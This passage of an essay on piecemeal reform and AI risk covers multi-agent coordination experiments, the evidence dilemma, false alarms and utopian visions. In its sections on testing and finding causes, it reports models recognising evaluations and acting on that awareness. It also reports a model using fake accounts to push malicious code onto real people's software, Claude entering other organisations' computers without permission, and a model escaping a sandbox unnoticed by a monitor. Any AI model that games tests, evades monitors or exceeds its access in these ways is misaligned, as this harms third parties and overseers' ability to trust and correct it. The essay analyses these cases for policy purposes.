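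*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and resist. It argues that companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind. Jedlička is probably right that this would not happen quietly, since many people already tell pollsters they are worried. But protest can come too late, as it did in Ithaca.

Governments might also tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes and employs its people. This suggests that good institutions can last for decades after a government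 finds another source of money, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed its people at all.

Another hope is that everyone will have a loyal AI system to look after their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose something like this, but they warn that every system could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want.

### When every user has an agent

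There is now some experimental evidence on what happens when each person's agent looks after that person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement. In one arrangement, every user had a separate agent, and the agents could send each other messages. In another, a single agent served everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got these results:

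| Setting | What the users shared | Separate agents | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research computing** | An overnight budget for AI use | 30% of the best possible value | 64% |
| **Software release** | Machines for testing code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% |
| **Clinic** | A fully booked calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% |
| **Group orders and trips** | A food order or booking | Honoured one user's special request about half as often as the single agent | |

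The separate agents failed for several reasons. In the computing task, 82 per cent of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in groups of four, but only 25 per cent did in groups of sixteen. In the group bookings, one agent often paid before reading another's message. Clinic agents running on Opus 5 often gave an urgent patient a later day instead of moving another patient's routine appointment.

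Unread messages and idle agents are ordinary coordination failures, and we can learn little from one simulated night about whether people would lose power over decades. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that a group will do well if each member has a capable agent.

Fairly simple changes closed much of the gap. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, and groups of four and eight then did better than the single agent. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's result from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. Both changes worked because somebody decided what mattered most and told the agents.

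*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also tested groups of nine agents with no lead agent and up to eight jobs to complete. With the model Sol, groups finished an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number, because the agents spread their requests better. Giving each agent a different number also worked with Gemini, but not with Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

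### The closing of decomp.dev

A small case from October 2026 resembles the argument about culture. Some hobbyists decompile old video games, reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. The website decomp.dev, started in 2024, tracked the progress of their projects. On 15 October its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, announced that the site was closing because the community side of decompilation had been "broken".

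AI models had made the work much faster. People began copying unfinished projects and having AI complete them, without contributing anything useful to the originals. Encounter wrote that the progress bars, once a way to keep volunteers motivated, had become "a hollow numbers game". The hobbyists had worked together partly because the job was too big for one person, and once AI changed that, they had less reason to cooperate.

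This is one administrator's account, and some of the decisions behind the closure were less innocent than taking the car on a sunny day. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter blamed people who abused the projects and did not think AI itself was the main problem. Decompilation also continues. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* makes clear that it was the site's public index that ended. People who only wanted to play an old game on a new computer may be better off. A reformer looking for urgent evils would be unlikely to list the end of a hobbyists' website, and many losses of this size could pass without anyone adding them up.

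### Votes, limits and reviews

One remedy is to let people vote on the combined result of their small decisions. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* says that markets present consumers with small decisions and only the government can offer voters the large ones, though special interests or a lack of foresight often keep it from doing so. In a thesis on three Michigan railway lines, John Michael Patrick recommended a transport authority to represent people who wanted trains to remain available for future use.

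Voters can still get it wrong. Suppose 600 Ithacans value the train at $10 a year and 400 value it at $47.50. Together they still value it at $25,000, but if the town proposes a tax of $20 each to cover the cost, 600 people vote against it and the train stops. A vote on AI would be harder still, because someone would have to describe the cumulative outcome on the ballot before anyone had seen it. Kahn didn't want governments to make most decisions, and in the late 1970s he led the deregulation of American airlines.

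Legislators can also limit the total. Odum's list of small-decision problems included acid rain, and in 1990 Congress set a limit on the sulphur dioxide that causes it. The limit for power plants would eventually be about 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half their 1980 emissions. Plants received allowances that they could use or sell, so no official had to judge whether the emissions from one more chimney mattered. By 2010 power plant emissions were well below the limit.

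Limits on AI are harder to define. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. A company could comply with the oversight rule by hiring someone to approve 480 AI decisions a day, one a minute for eight hours. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries without the rule may grow richer.

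A regular review of the whole is easier to start. It could track labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular writing and music comes from people. It should compare each figure with its value in one year, such as 2020, so that the baseline doesn't shift. But someone has to act on the results. Odum had little confidence in the American environmental agencies, which he thought got caught up in bureaucracy and left decisions to lower levels by default. He also noted that politicians find it easier to decide about one tract of land than to adopt a plan for a region.

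### A longer list of evils or an ideal

None of these remedies requires a picture of the perfect society. Congress could limit sulphur dioxide because acid rain was killing fish, and the people of Ithaca needed only to know that they wanted a train. A reformer could handle many such cases by counting two more kinds of loss as evils: losing an option people would have paid to keep, and losing the power to change course. Popper already cared a great deal about the second.

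The longer list is harder to agree on, though. Popper expected people to agree about evils because those who suffer can describe them. Nobody can yet describe what it is like to live under a government that doesn't need its citizens, so people will disagree about this danger much as they disagreed about SB 1047.

The list also helps least with the milder future, in which people are rich and comfortable but decide very little. Some would gladly accept that future and others would call it a disaster, depending on what they think self-government is for. Kulveit and colleagues say that we lack "a compelling positive vision" of how people could keep real influence alongside very capable AI, and that limits and measurements ultimately depend on a clearer idea of what we want. MacAskill tries to supply some of that vision with his idea of viatopia, which doesn't name a final destination.

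People can probably agree on a minimum without such a vision. A country could require that a human judge be able to overrule any automated judgment, whatever its citizens think about the purpose of work. But it would have to discuss what it wants human judges, teachers and officials for before deciding how many to keep when machines do those jobs more cheaply.

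## Whether AI harms show themselves in time to be repaired

Kahn worked out what the train was worth to him after the railway had closed the line. Piecemeal reform needs people to find out sooner than that. It can repair a harm only under three conditions:

1. People can see the harm.
2. They can trace it to a cause that they are able to change.
3. They can correct it before it becomes permanent.

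A baker who puts too much salt in the bread meets all three conditions the same day. Asbestos was a much worse case. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. But the cancers it causes usually appear decades after someone breathes the dust, and doctors cannot remove the fibres. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

### Waiting for evidence

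If a careful study of an AI model takes two years, and the model's maker releases a replacement every four months, the results will describe a model six versions old. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this kind of problem the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

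People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy usually want regulators to meet a high standard of proof before they act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before, and companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, so the evidence that reaches a legislature is a biased sample. The paper adds that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s.

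The history shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is always unreasonable. Casper and his co-authors draw a modest proposal from this history. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence, such as duties to document models, report incidents and give independent auditors access. Narayanan and Kapoor want much the same, and Narayanan signed a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites. The two sides disagree mainly about what governments should do while the evidence is coming in.

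A draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in 2026 sets a high standard of proof for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The requirement that a risk be imminent could also prevent the government from acting on harms that develop slowly, like the cancer risk from asbestos, which nobody could have called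 imminent in 1898.

### When a model suspects a test

Testing a model before release ought to reveal some harms before anyone suffers them, and it works best if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's account of the report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test before release, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

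Clean test results are weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model can usually tell when it is being tested. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model never misbehaves in a test, while a dangerous one has a one-in-five chance of misbehaving in each run unless it recognises the test. The officials do 20 runs and see nothing wrong. If the model can't recognise tests, a dangerous one would pass all 20 only about 1 per cent of the time, so the chance that this model is dangerous falls to about 1 in 800. If a dangerous model recognises 96 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, it would pass all 20 about 85 per cent of the time. The officials should then still put the chance of danger at 8.6 per cent, only slightly below their original 10 per cent.

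Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like that. A model can consider whether it is being tested and conclude that it isn't, or conclude that it is and do the same thing anyway. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring the effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where its awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. They found such cases in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without one, outsiders can't tell how far to discount a good result.

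Bad test results are still informative. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the older Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

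Tests can still reveal that a model is dangerous, but they have become worse at showing that it is safe. Newer models did better in the same kind of test, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests.

### Finding the cause

People may notice a harm only long after it happens, even when they have a complete record of it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' computers without permission. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant,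 and found nothing else as serious.

The cause was easier to establish. The same outside partner had built the test in all four cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error, which an engineer can fix, had connected the system to the open internet.

Finding out why a model made a particular choice is harder, and investigators rely heavily on the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything down may leave investigators much less reasoning to examine.

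AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a version without the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed complicated steps. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

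### What can change in eighteen months

AISI repaired its own procedures quickly after the July incident. It stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

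Legislatures take longer. On 19 November three members of Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety requirements, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A fuller draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. If the bill passes, the emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

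How far AI advances in 18 months depends on the measure. One measure is the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI can complete unaided, counted as the time a human expert would need. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow to about 4.8 times (2^2.25) its starting value in 18 months. If AI could complete tasks that take an expert one hour when the bill passes, it could complete tasks that take nearly five hours 18 months later.

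That estimate dates from late 2025, and progress may have sped up since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On one index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, 18 months would bring about 34 months of progress at the old pace. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

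The same index gives a rate of only 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Applying these rates to AISI's doubling time is therefore only a rough exercise, but it shows how much depends on them:

| Pace | Doubling time | Task length after 18 months, starting from 1 hour |
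|---|---|---|
| AISI's estimate | 8 months | 4.8 hours |
| 1.4 times as fast | 5.7 months | 8.9 hours |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 22.6 hours |

Officials who write a rule for agents that work for an hour may have to apply it to agents that work for the equivalent of three days in an office, though longer tasks are not harms in themselves.

Outsiders also had trouble seeing the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in a private version the company thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated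 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The company may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, but this is the selective disclosure that Casper and his co-authors worry about.

Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

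Anthropic decided not to wait for harm because it judged that by the time anyone could clearly observe the acceleration, it might have too little time to prepare. That decision is hard to reconcile with its draft bill, which would require a government to show that a danger was imminent.

### The cost of false alarms

Acting on expected harms means sometimes acting against harms that would never have occurred. The European Environment Agency examined this problem in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covered asbestos and other hazards for which governments had ignored early warnings. Critics objected that the agency had picked cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. Studying only such cases makes early action look justified every time, because it leaves out the false alarms.

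In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which a government regulates a risk that proves not to exist. They found only four examples among 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. Most of the others were real risks, risks that scientists were still arguing about, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

The four were the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and the swine flu of 1976. That year the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 400 extra cases in all. The mistake over saccharin did less damage but took longer to correct. Congress required a cancer warning in 1977 because studies had found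 that saccharin caused cancer in rats, and dropped it only in 2000, after researchers had shown that the mechanism did not apply to people.

Hansen and Tickner's study shows that many well-known stories of needless regulation are wrong. But its count of four false alarms in 88 cases can't be used to estimate how often precautions are right, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of disputed cases, not a random sample of regulations. They also set aside unresolved cases, some of which may yet turn out to be false alarms.

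Besides the fears about GPT-2 and elections, people who distrust early action on AI can point to failed forecasts about jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might be able to do, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. Ten years later unemployment was below 4 per cent. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. The United States now has more radiologists than it had then, and if hospitals had taken his advice, patients would be waiting longer for their scans.

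These examples are as selectively chosen as the asbestos example. Other warnings about AI came true early. In May 2026 AISI predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the relevant properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Nobody seems to have reviewed AI forecasts the way Hansen and Tickner reviewed environmental alarms. Until someone does, a false alarm is mainly a reason to choose precautions that governments can withdraw, and to set a date for reconsidering them so that they don't linger like the saccharin label, which stayed for 23 years.

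### Which AI harms people can repair

AI harms differ a great deal in how well they meet the three conditions:

| Harm | Can people see it? | Can they trace it? | Can they correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security flaws in software** | Yes, once someone finds them | Yes | Usually, if users install the fix before attackers strike |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Yes, because victims complain | Often to a website or tool | Partly, since copies survive |
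| **Agents that escape from tests** | Yes, sometimes months late | So far | So far |
| **Companion chatbots and suicide** | Often only after a death | Disputed | Only for later users |
| **Gradual loss of human influence** | Poorly | Poorly | Less easily the longer it lasts |
| **An epidemic designed with AI** | Once people fall ill | With difficulty | Not for the first victims, and perhaps not for many others |
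| **A powerful system that hides its aims** | Perhaps not | Only if its records are reliable | Not if it can resist correction |

The first three suit Popper's and Lindblom's methods well, as long as someone keeps looking for harm. Companion chatbots suit them in part, but the families were harmed in the process. With the last three, waiting for the harm may leave nothing to repair, so people have to rely on measures taken beforehand, including the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

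Even a harm that fails all three conditions may have smaller precursors that meet them. Nobody can undo an epidemic, but someone who wants to build a virus may have to order DNA, and the supplier can check the order. A reformer can treat a suspicious order as a concrete evil and improve the checks whenever one gets through. A system that hides its aims might likewise reveal them while it is still weak, as Kapoor and Narayanan think the agents of 2026 did. But spotting this depends on observing models when they don't detect that they are being tested, which evaluators are finding harder.

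## Whether shared visions of the future coordinate and motivate people

When nobody has yet suffered a harm, precautions against it need support from people who have no grievance. A picture of a good future might motivate them to give more time or money. It might also coordinate people or countries with different interests, so that they choose actions that fit together. It can do one without the other. Members of a crowd may all be motivated to march but want different utopias, while rival shipping companies can coordinate by keeping to the same side of a channel without being enthusiastic about it.

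Leão considers motivation the most dangerous practical problem for piecemeal reform. In 1933, liberal democracies seemed unable to end the Depression, while the Nazi and Soviet governments each offered a story about who was to blame and a radical plan. Leão asks whether people will ever fight as hard to remove evils one at a time as they will for an inspiring ideal. Psychologists have tested a much milder version of this question.

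### Imagining an ideal society

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, ran an experiment with 201 Americans. Some wrote a short description of their ideal society, and a control group did not. All then rated how much they wanted to help change their society, for example by volunteering or donating. On a seven-point scale, the utopia writers averaged 4.76 and the control group 4.34. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen utopia writer would want to help more than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60 per cent of the time. The utopia writers were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to think it fair.

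The order of thoughts mattered in another experiment, with 197 people. Those who described their ideal society first wanted to do more than the control groups did, whether or not they then described the present one. Those who described the present society first and the ideal second were no keener than people who had not thought about an ideal.

In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) tried to find out which parts of people's visions of the future matter for their support for change. In eight studies, 595 people imagined society in 2050 after a change such as success against climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana. They rated how crime, inequality, technology and people's character would differ from today. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with support for the change now. This doesn't show that the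 expectation causes the support, because someone who already wants marijuana to be legal may expect nicer people in a society that allows it.

*Envisioning Change* (Badaan, Akil and colleagues, 2022) later tested a model in which imagining a utopia makes people more hopeful and hope makes them more willing to act together. It found preliminary support for only some parts of the model.

### Green cities and robot servants

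In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people one of two ready-made utopias instead of asking them to describe their own. One was a city with clean energy, plenty of wildlife and just enough for everyone to share. The other was a city where robots and advanced computers met almost every human need and everyone was rich.

In the first study, with 124 people, neither vision made readers want more social change overall. Among those who read about the green city, though, people who liked it more wanted more change and were more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the robot city made no difference to either outcome. In a second study, with 288 people, readers of the green vision planned more environmental action than the other groups. They also believed more strongly that ordinary people could help create the city they had read about.

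This comparison is biased towards the green city, because environmentalists probably like it more and were more likely to donate anyway, and the second study mostly asked about environmental plans. Still, the researchers plausibly suggest that people may expect advanced technology to arrive whatever they do, and see no part for themselves in building it. Many published descriptions of life with superintelligence resemble the robot city, so they may please readers without giving them any reason to act.

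### Fantasies that lower effort

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long argued that enjoying a fantasy can substitute for pursuing it. Kappes and Oettingen tested this on American students in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011). The last column gives the share of the variation between students that the fantasy accounted for.

| What students imagined | What the comparison group imagined | Students | Effect of the positive fantasy | Share of variation |
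|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking wonderful in high heels | The drawbacks as well | 164 | Systolic blood pressure fell by 1.7 mmHg instead of rising by 0.2 | 2% |
| Winning a $200 essay prize | Things going badly | 50 | Felt less energetic (2.2 against 2.8 out of 5) | 8% |
| A perfect week | The coming week, without instructions to be positive | 40 | Felt less energetic (2.3 against 3.0 out of 5) | 16% |

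A week later, the students who had imagined a perfect week also reported getting less done. In a fourth experiment, a fantasy lowered energy more when it satisfied a pressing need, which suggests that describing relief to desperate people may be a poor way to motivate them.

All of these fantasies were personal, and the samples were small. Oettingen's usual remedy is to imagine the desired future and then the present obstacles to it. In the experiment on the order of thoughts, imagining a utopia worked as well without that second step. Fernando, Burden and colleagues suggest that people who describe an ideal society compare it with their own without being told to. A student can briefly enjoy an imagined prize as if she had already won it, but someone imagining a society without poverty probably finds it harder to forget that poverty still exists.

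One study applies the idea to whole societies. According to *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, the more positively *USA Today*'s economy pages described the future during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the more American share prices fell in the following week and month. Discover's *An optimistic president portends economic disaster* reports that output and employment also declined after more positive inaugural addresses. But there have been only about twenty inaugural addresses since the New Deal, and presidents may simply sound most cheerful at the peak of a boom.

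### Good futures compared with bad ones

Climate researchers have compared the two approaches to reform, though not in order to test Popper. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked some people to imagine a future in which humanity had dealt with climate change and others to imagine one in which it had not. The table shows how strongly each group then intended to act, on a seven-point scale.

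| What people thought about | First study (413 people) | Second study (440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **A good future** | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| **A bad future** | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| **The state of the climate now** | Not tested | 3.93 |
| **Nothing in particular** | 3.63 | 3.35 |

In the first study, imagining a good future had the largest effect, about a third of a standard deviation above no task. In the second, which was preregistered, it did not. Imagining a good future made people more hopeful but also less afraid, and fear correlated much more strongly with the intention to act than hope did. Thinking about the present state of the climate worked about as well as imagining a terrible future. This modestly supports reformers who start from existing evils.

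Much larger studies have not settled the matter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 short exercises on 7,624 people. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act. Why* (2025), imagining the future motivated action most, especially when the scene involved the participants themselves or people close to them. Participants imagined suffering the effects of climate change in one of these exercises and wrote to a child in another.

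*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) describes tests of 17 other exercises on 31,324 Americans. The most consistent one, which told people how much they could achieve together and how good acting would feel, raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. An exercise about guilt and historical responsibility had no significant effect on advocacy. Vlasceanu, one of the researchers, concluded in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that scaring people does not work for collective action. But guilt over past emissions differs from fear for one's own family, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Neither winning exercise asked people to imagine an ideal society.

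None of these experiments measured whether a vision changed a law or a government's budget. Most recorded people's intentions shortly after the exercise, and people often fail to act on such intentions.

### Where to meet in New York

A vision could help people coordinate even if it motivated nobody. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point. People converge on it because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too, and they don't have to think it is the best option.

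Focal points can also help people coordinate when their interests conflict. Schelling asked people to imagine splitting $100 with a partner. Each would write down a claim, and both would get nothing if the claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

An obvious choice coordinates people much less well when it favours one side. In a study published in 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked pairs of people in Chicago to pick the same skyscraper without talking. When every match paid both partners the same, about nine in ten people picked the Sears Tower, then the tallest and most famous. When one partner would earn a dollar more from a match on the Sears Tower and the other a dollar more from a match on a different building, only about six in ten picked the Sears Tower.

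### Two degrees

The climate temperature targets are probably the best example. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than about two degrees would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. The European Union adopted two degrees as a limit in 1996, and by 2010 nearly every government had accepted it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to keep warming well below two degrees and to try for 1.5. Scientists do not expect anything special to happen at exactly 2.0 degrees. Carlo and Julia Jaeger argued in 2011 that the number works as a focal point on which governments can converge.

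The 1.5-degree figure did affect policy. After Paris, governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change how warming could be held to that level, and in 2018 the panel answered that net carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach zero around 2050. Britain's official climate advisers used that finding to recommend a net-zero target for 2050. In 2019 Parliament put the target into law, replacing a planned cut of 80 per cent. By 2023 countries with some kind of net-zero target produced about nine-tenths of the world's economic output.

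The effect on the climate is harder to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without a target. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5 degrees when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels explain part of the improvement, and fossil fuel emissions have continued to rise.

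One weakness of a temperature limit is that it does not specify how much each country must cut its emissions. Experiments that the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012 showed another. Groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. They usually succeeded when they knew exactly how much they needed, and nearly always failed when they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range. A limit on AI would have the same problem, since nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it.

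The two-degree target also limits a harm rather than describing a good society, so Sweden and Saudi Arabia could both accept it without agreeing on how anyone should live. The strongest example of a shared aim that coordinates governments is therefore fairly close to what Popper recommended.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

Drexler hopes that the prospect of Paretotopia, a future so rich that almost everyone gains by cooperating, can reduce the conflict of interests itself. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler made the case in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). A later essay with the same title compares a world with fixed resources, one with 50 per cent more and one with a thousand times more.

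Suppose two rivals each hold half of everything, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. They can split future wealth evenly, or one can try to seize 90 per cent of it. If the attempt fails, the conflict prevents any growth and both keep what they have now.

| Growth in total resources | Doublings from an even split | Doublings from seizing 90% | Chance of success that makes the attempt worthwhile |
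|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0.85 | Any |
| **50 per cent** | 0.58 | 1.43 | Over 41% |
| **A thousandfold** | 9.97 | 10.81 | Over 92% |

Seizing 90 per cent is worth an extra 0.85 doublings in every row. Growth therefore leaves the reward for greed unchanged on this measure, but it gives the greedy side far more to lose. A logarithmic formula values each doubling the same at any scale. According to the essay, however, most people would care more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, which strengthens the case for sharing.

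The argument works only if both sides understand and believe the prospect in advance, and if the richer side cannot conquer the poorer one. The essay maintains that stable defence is possible between unequal powers but leaves the demonstration for elsewhere, which is a large gap when the resource is superintelligence.

A bigger prize can also cause more fighting. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas studied Colombia's civil war and found that violence increased in oil-producing districts when the price of oil rose, and in coffee-growing districts when the price of coffee fell. Armed groups could seize oil revenue, whereas a higher coffee price raised wages and gave people a reason to stay on the farm. Drexler's hope depends on whether wealth from AI will be more like coffee income, which reaches people as wages, or oil revenue, which armed groups can seize.

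A binding promise to share the wealth would make the vision easier to believe. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a substantial share of the world economy.

### Designing futures with AI

Several organisations have asked people to design good futures with AI. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, held a contest for descriptions of the year 2045. Entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years and that the world had avoided catastrophe. In 2025 the Foresight Institute published two hopeful scenarios for 2035. In one, people rely on powerful AI tools instead of autonomous agents. In the other, many separate groups develop technologies that favour defence over attack.

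Such exercises show that people can invent attractive futures, but not that people with opposed interests would accept the same one. Researchers could test this by giving some negotiating teams a shared picture of the future and others none, then comparing the agreements they reach.

Surveys suggest that Americans roughly agree on what AI should be used for. In Pew's June 2025 survey, about two-thirds thought it should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, and 73 per cent wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they can show it is safe, or should never build it. These answers show which uses of AI people would accept and on what conditions, but they show little about what kind of society people want to live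 in once the technology arrives.

### When a shared vision starts a race

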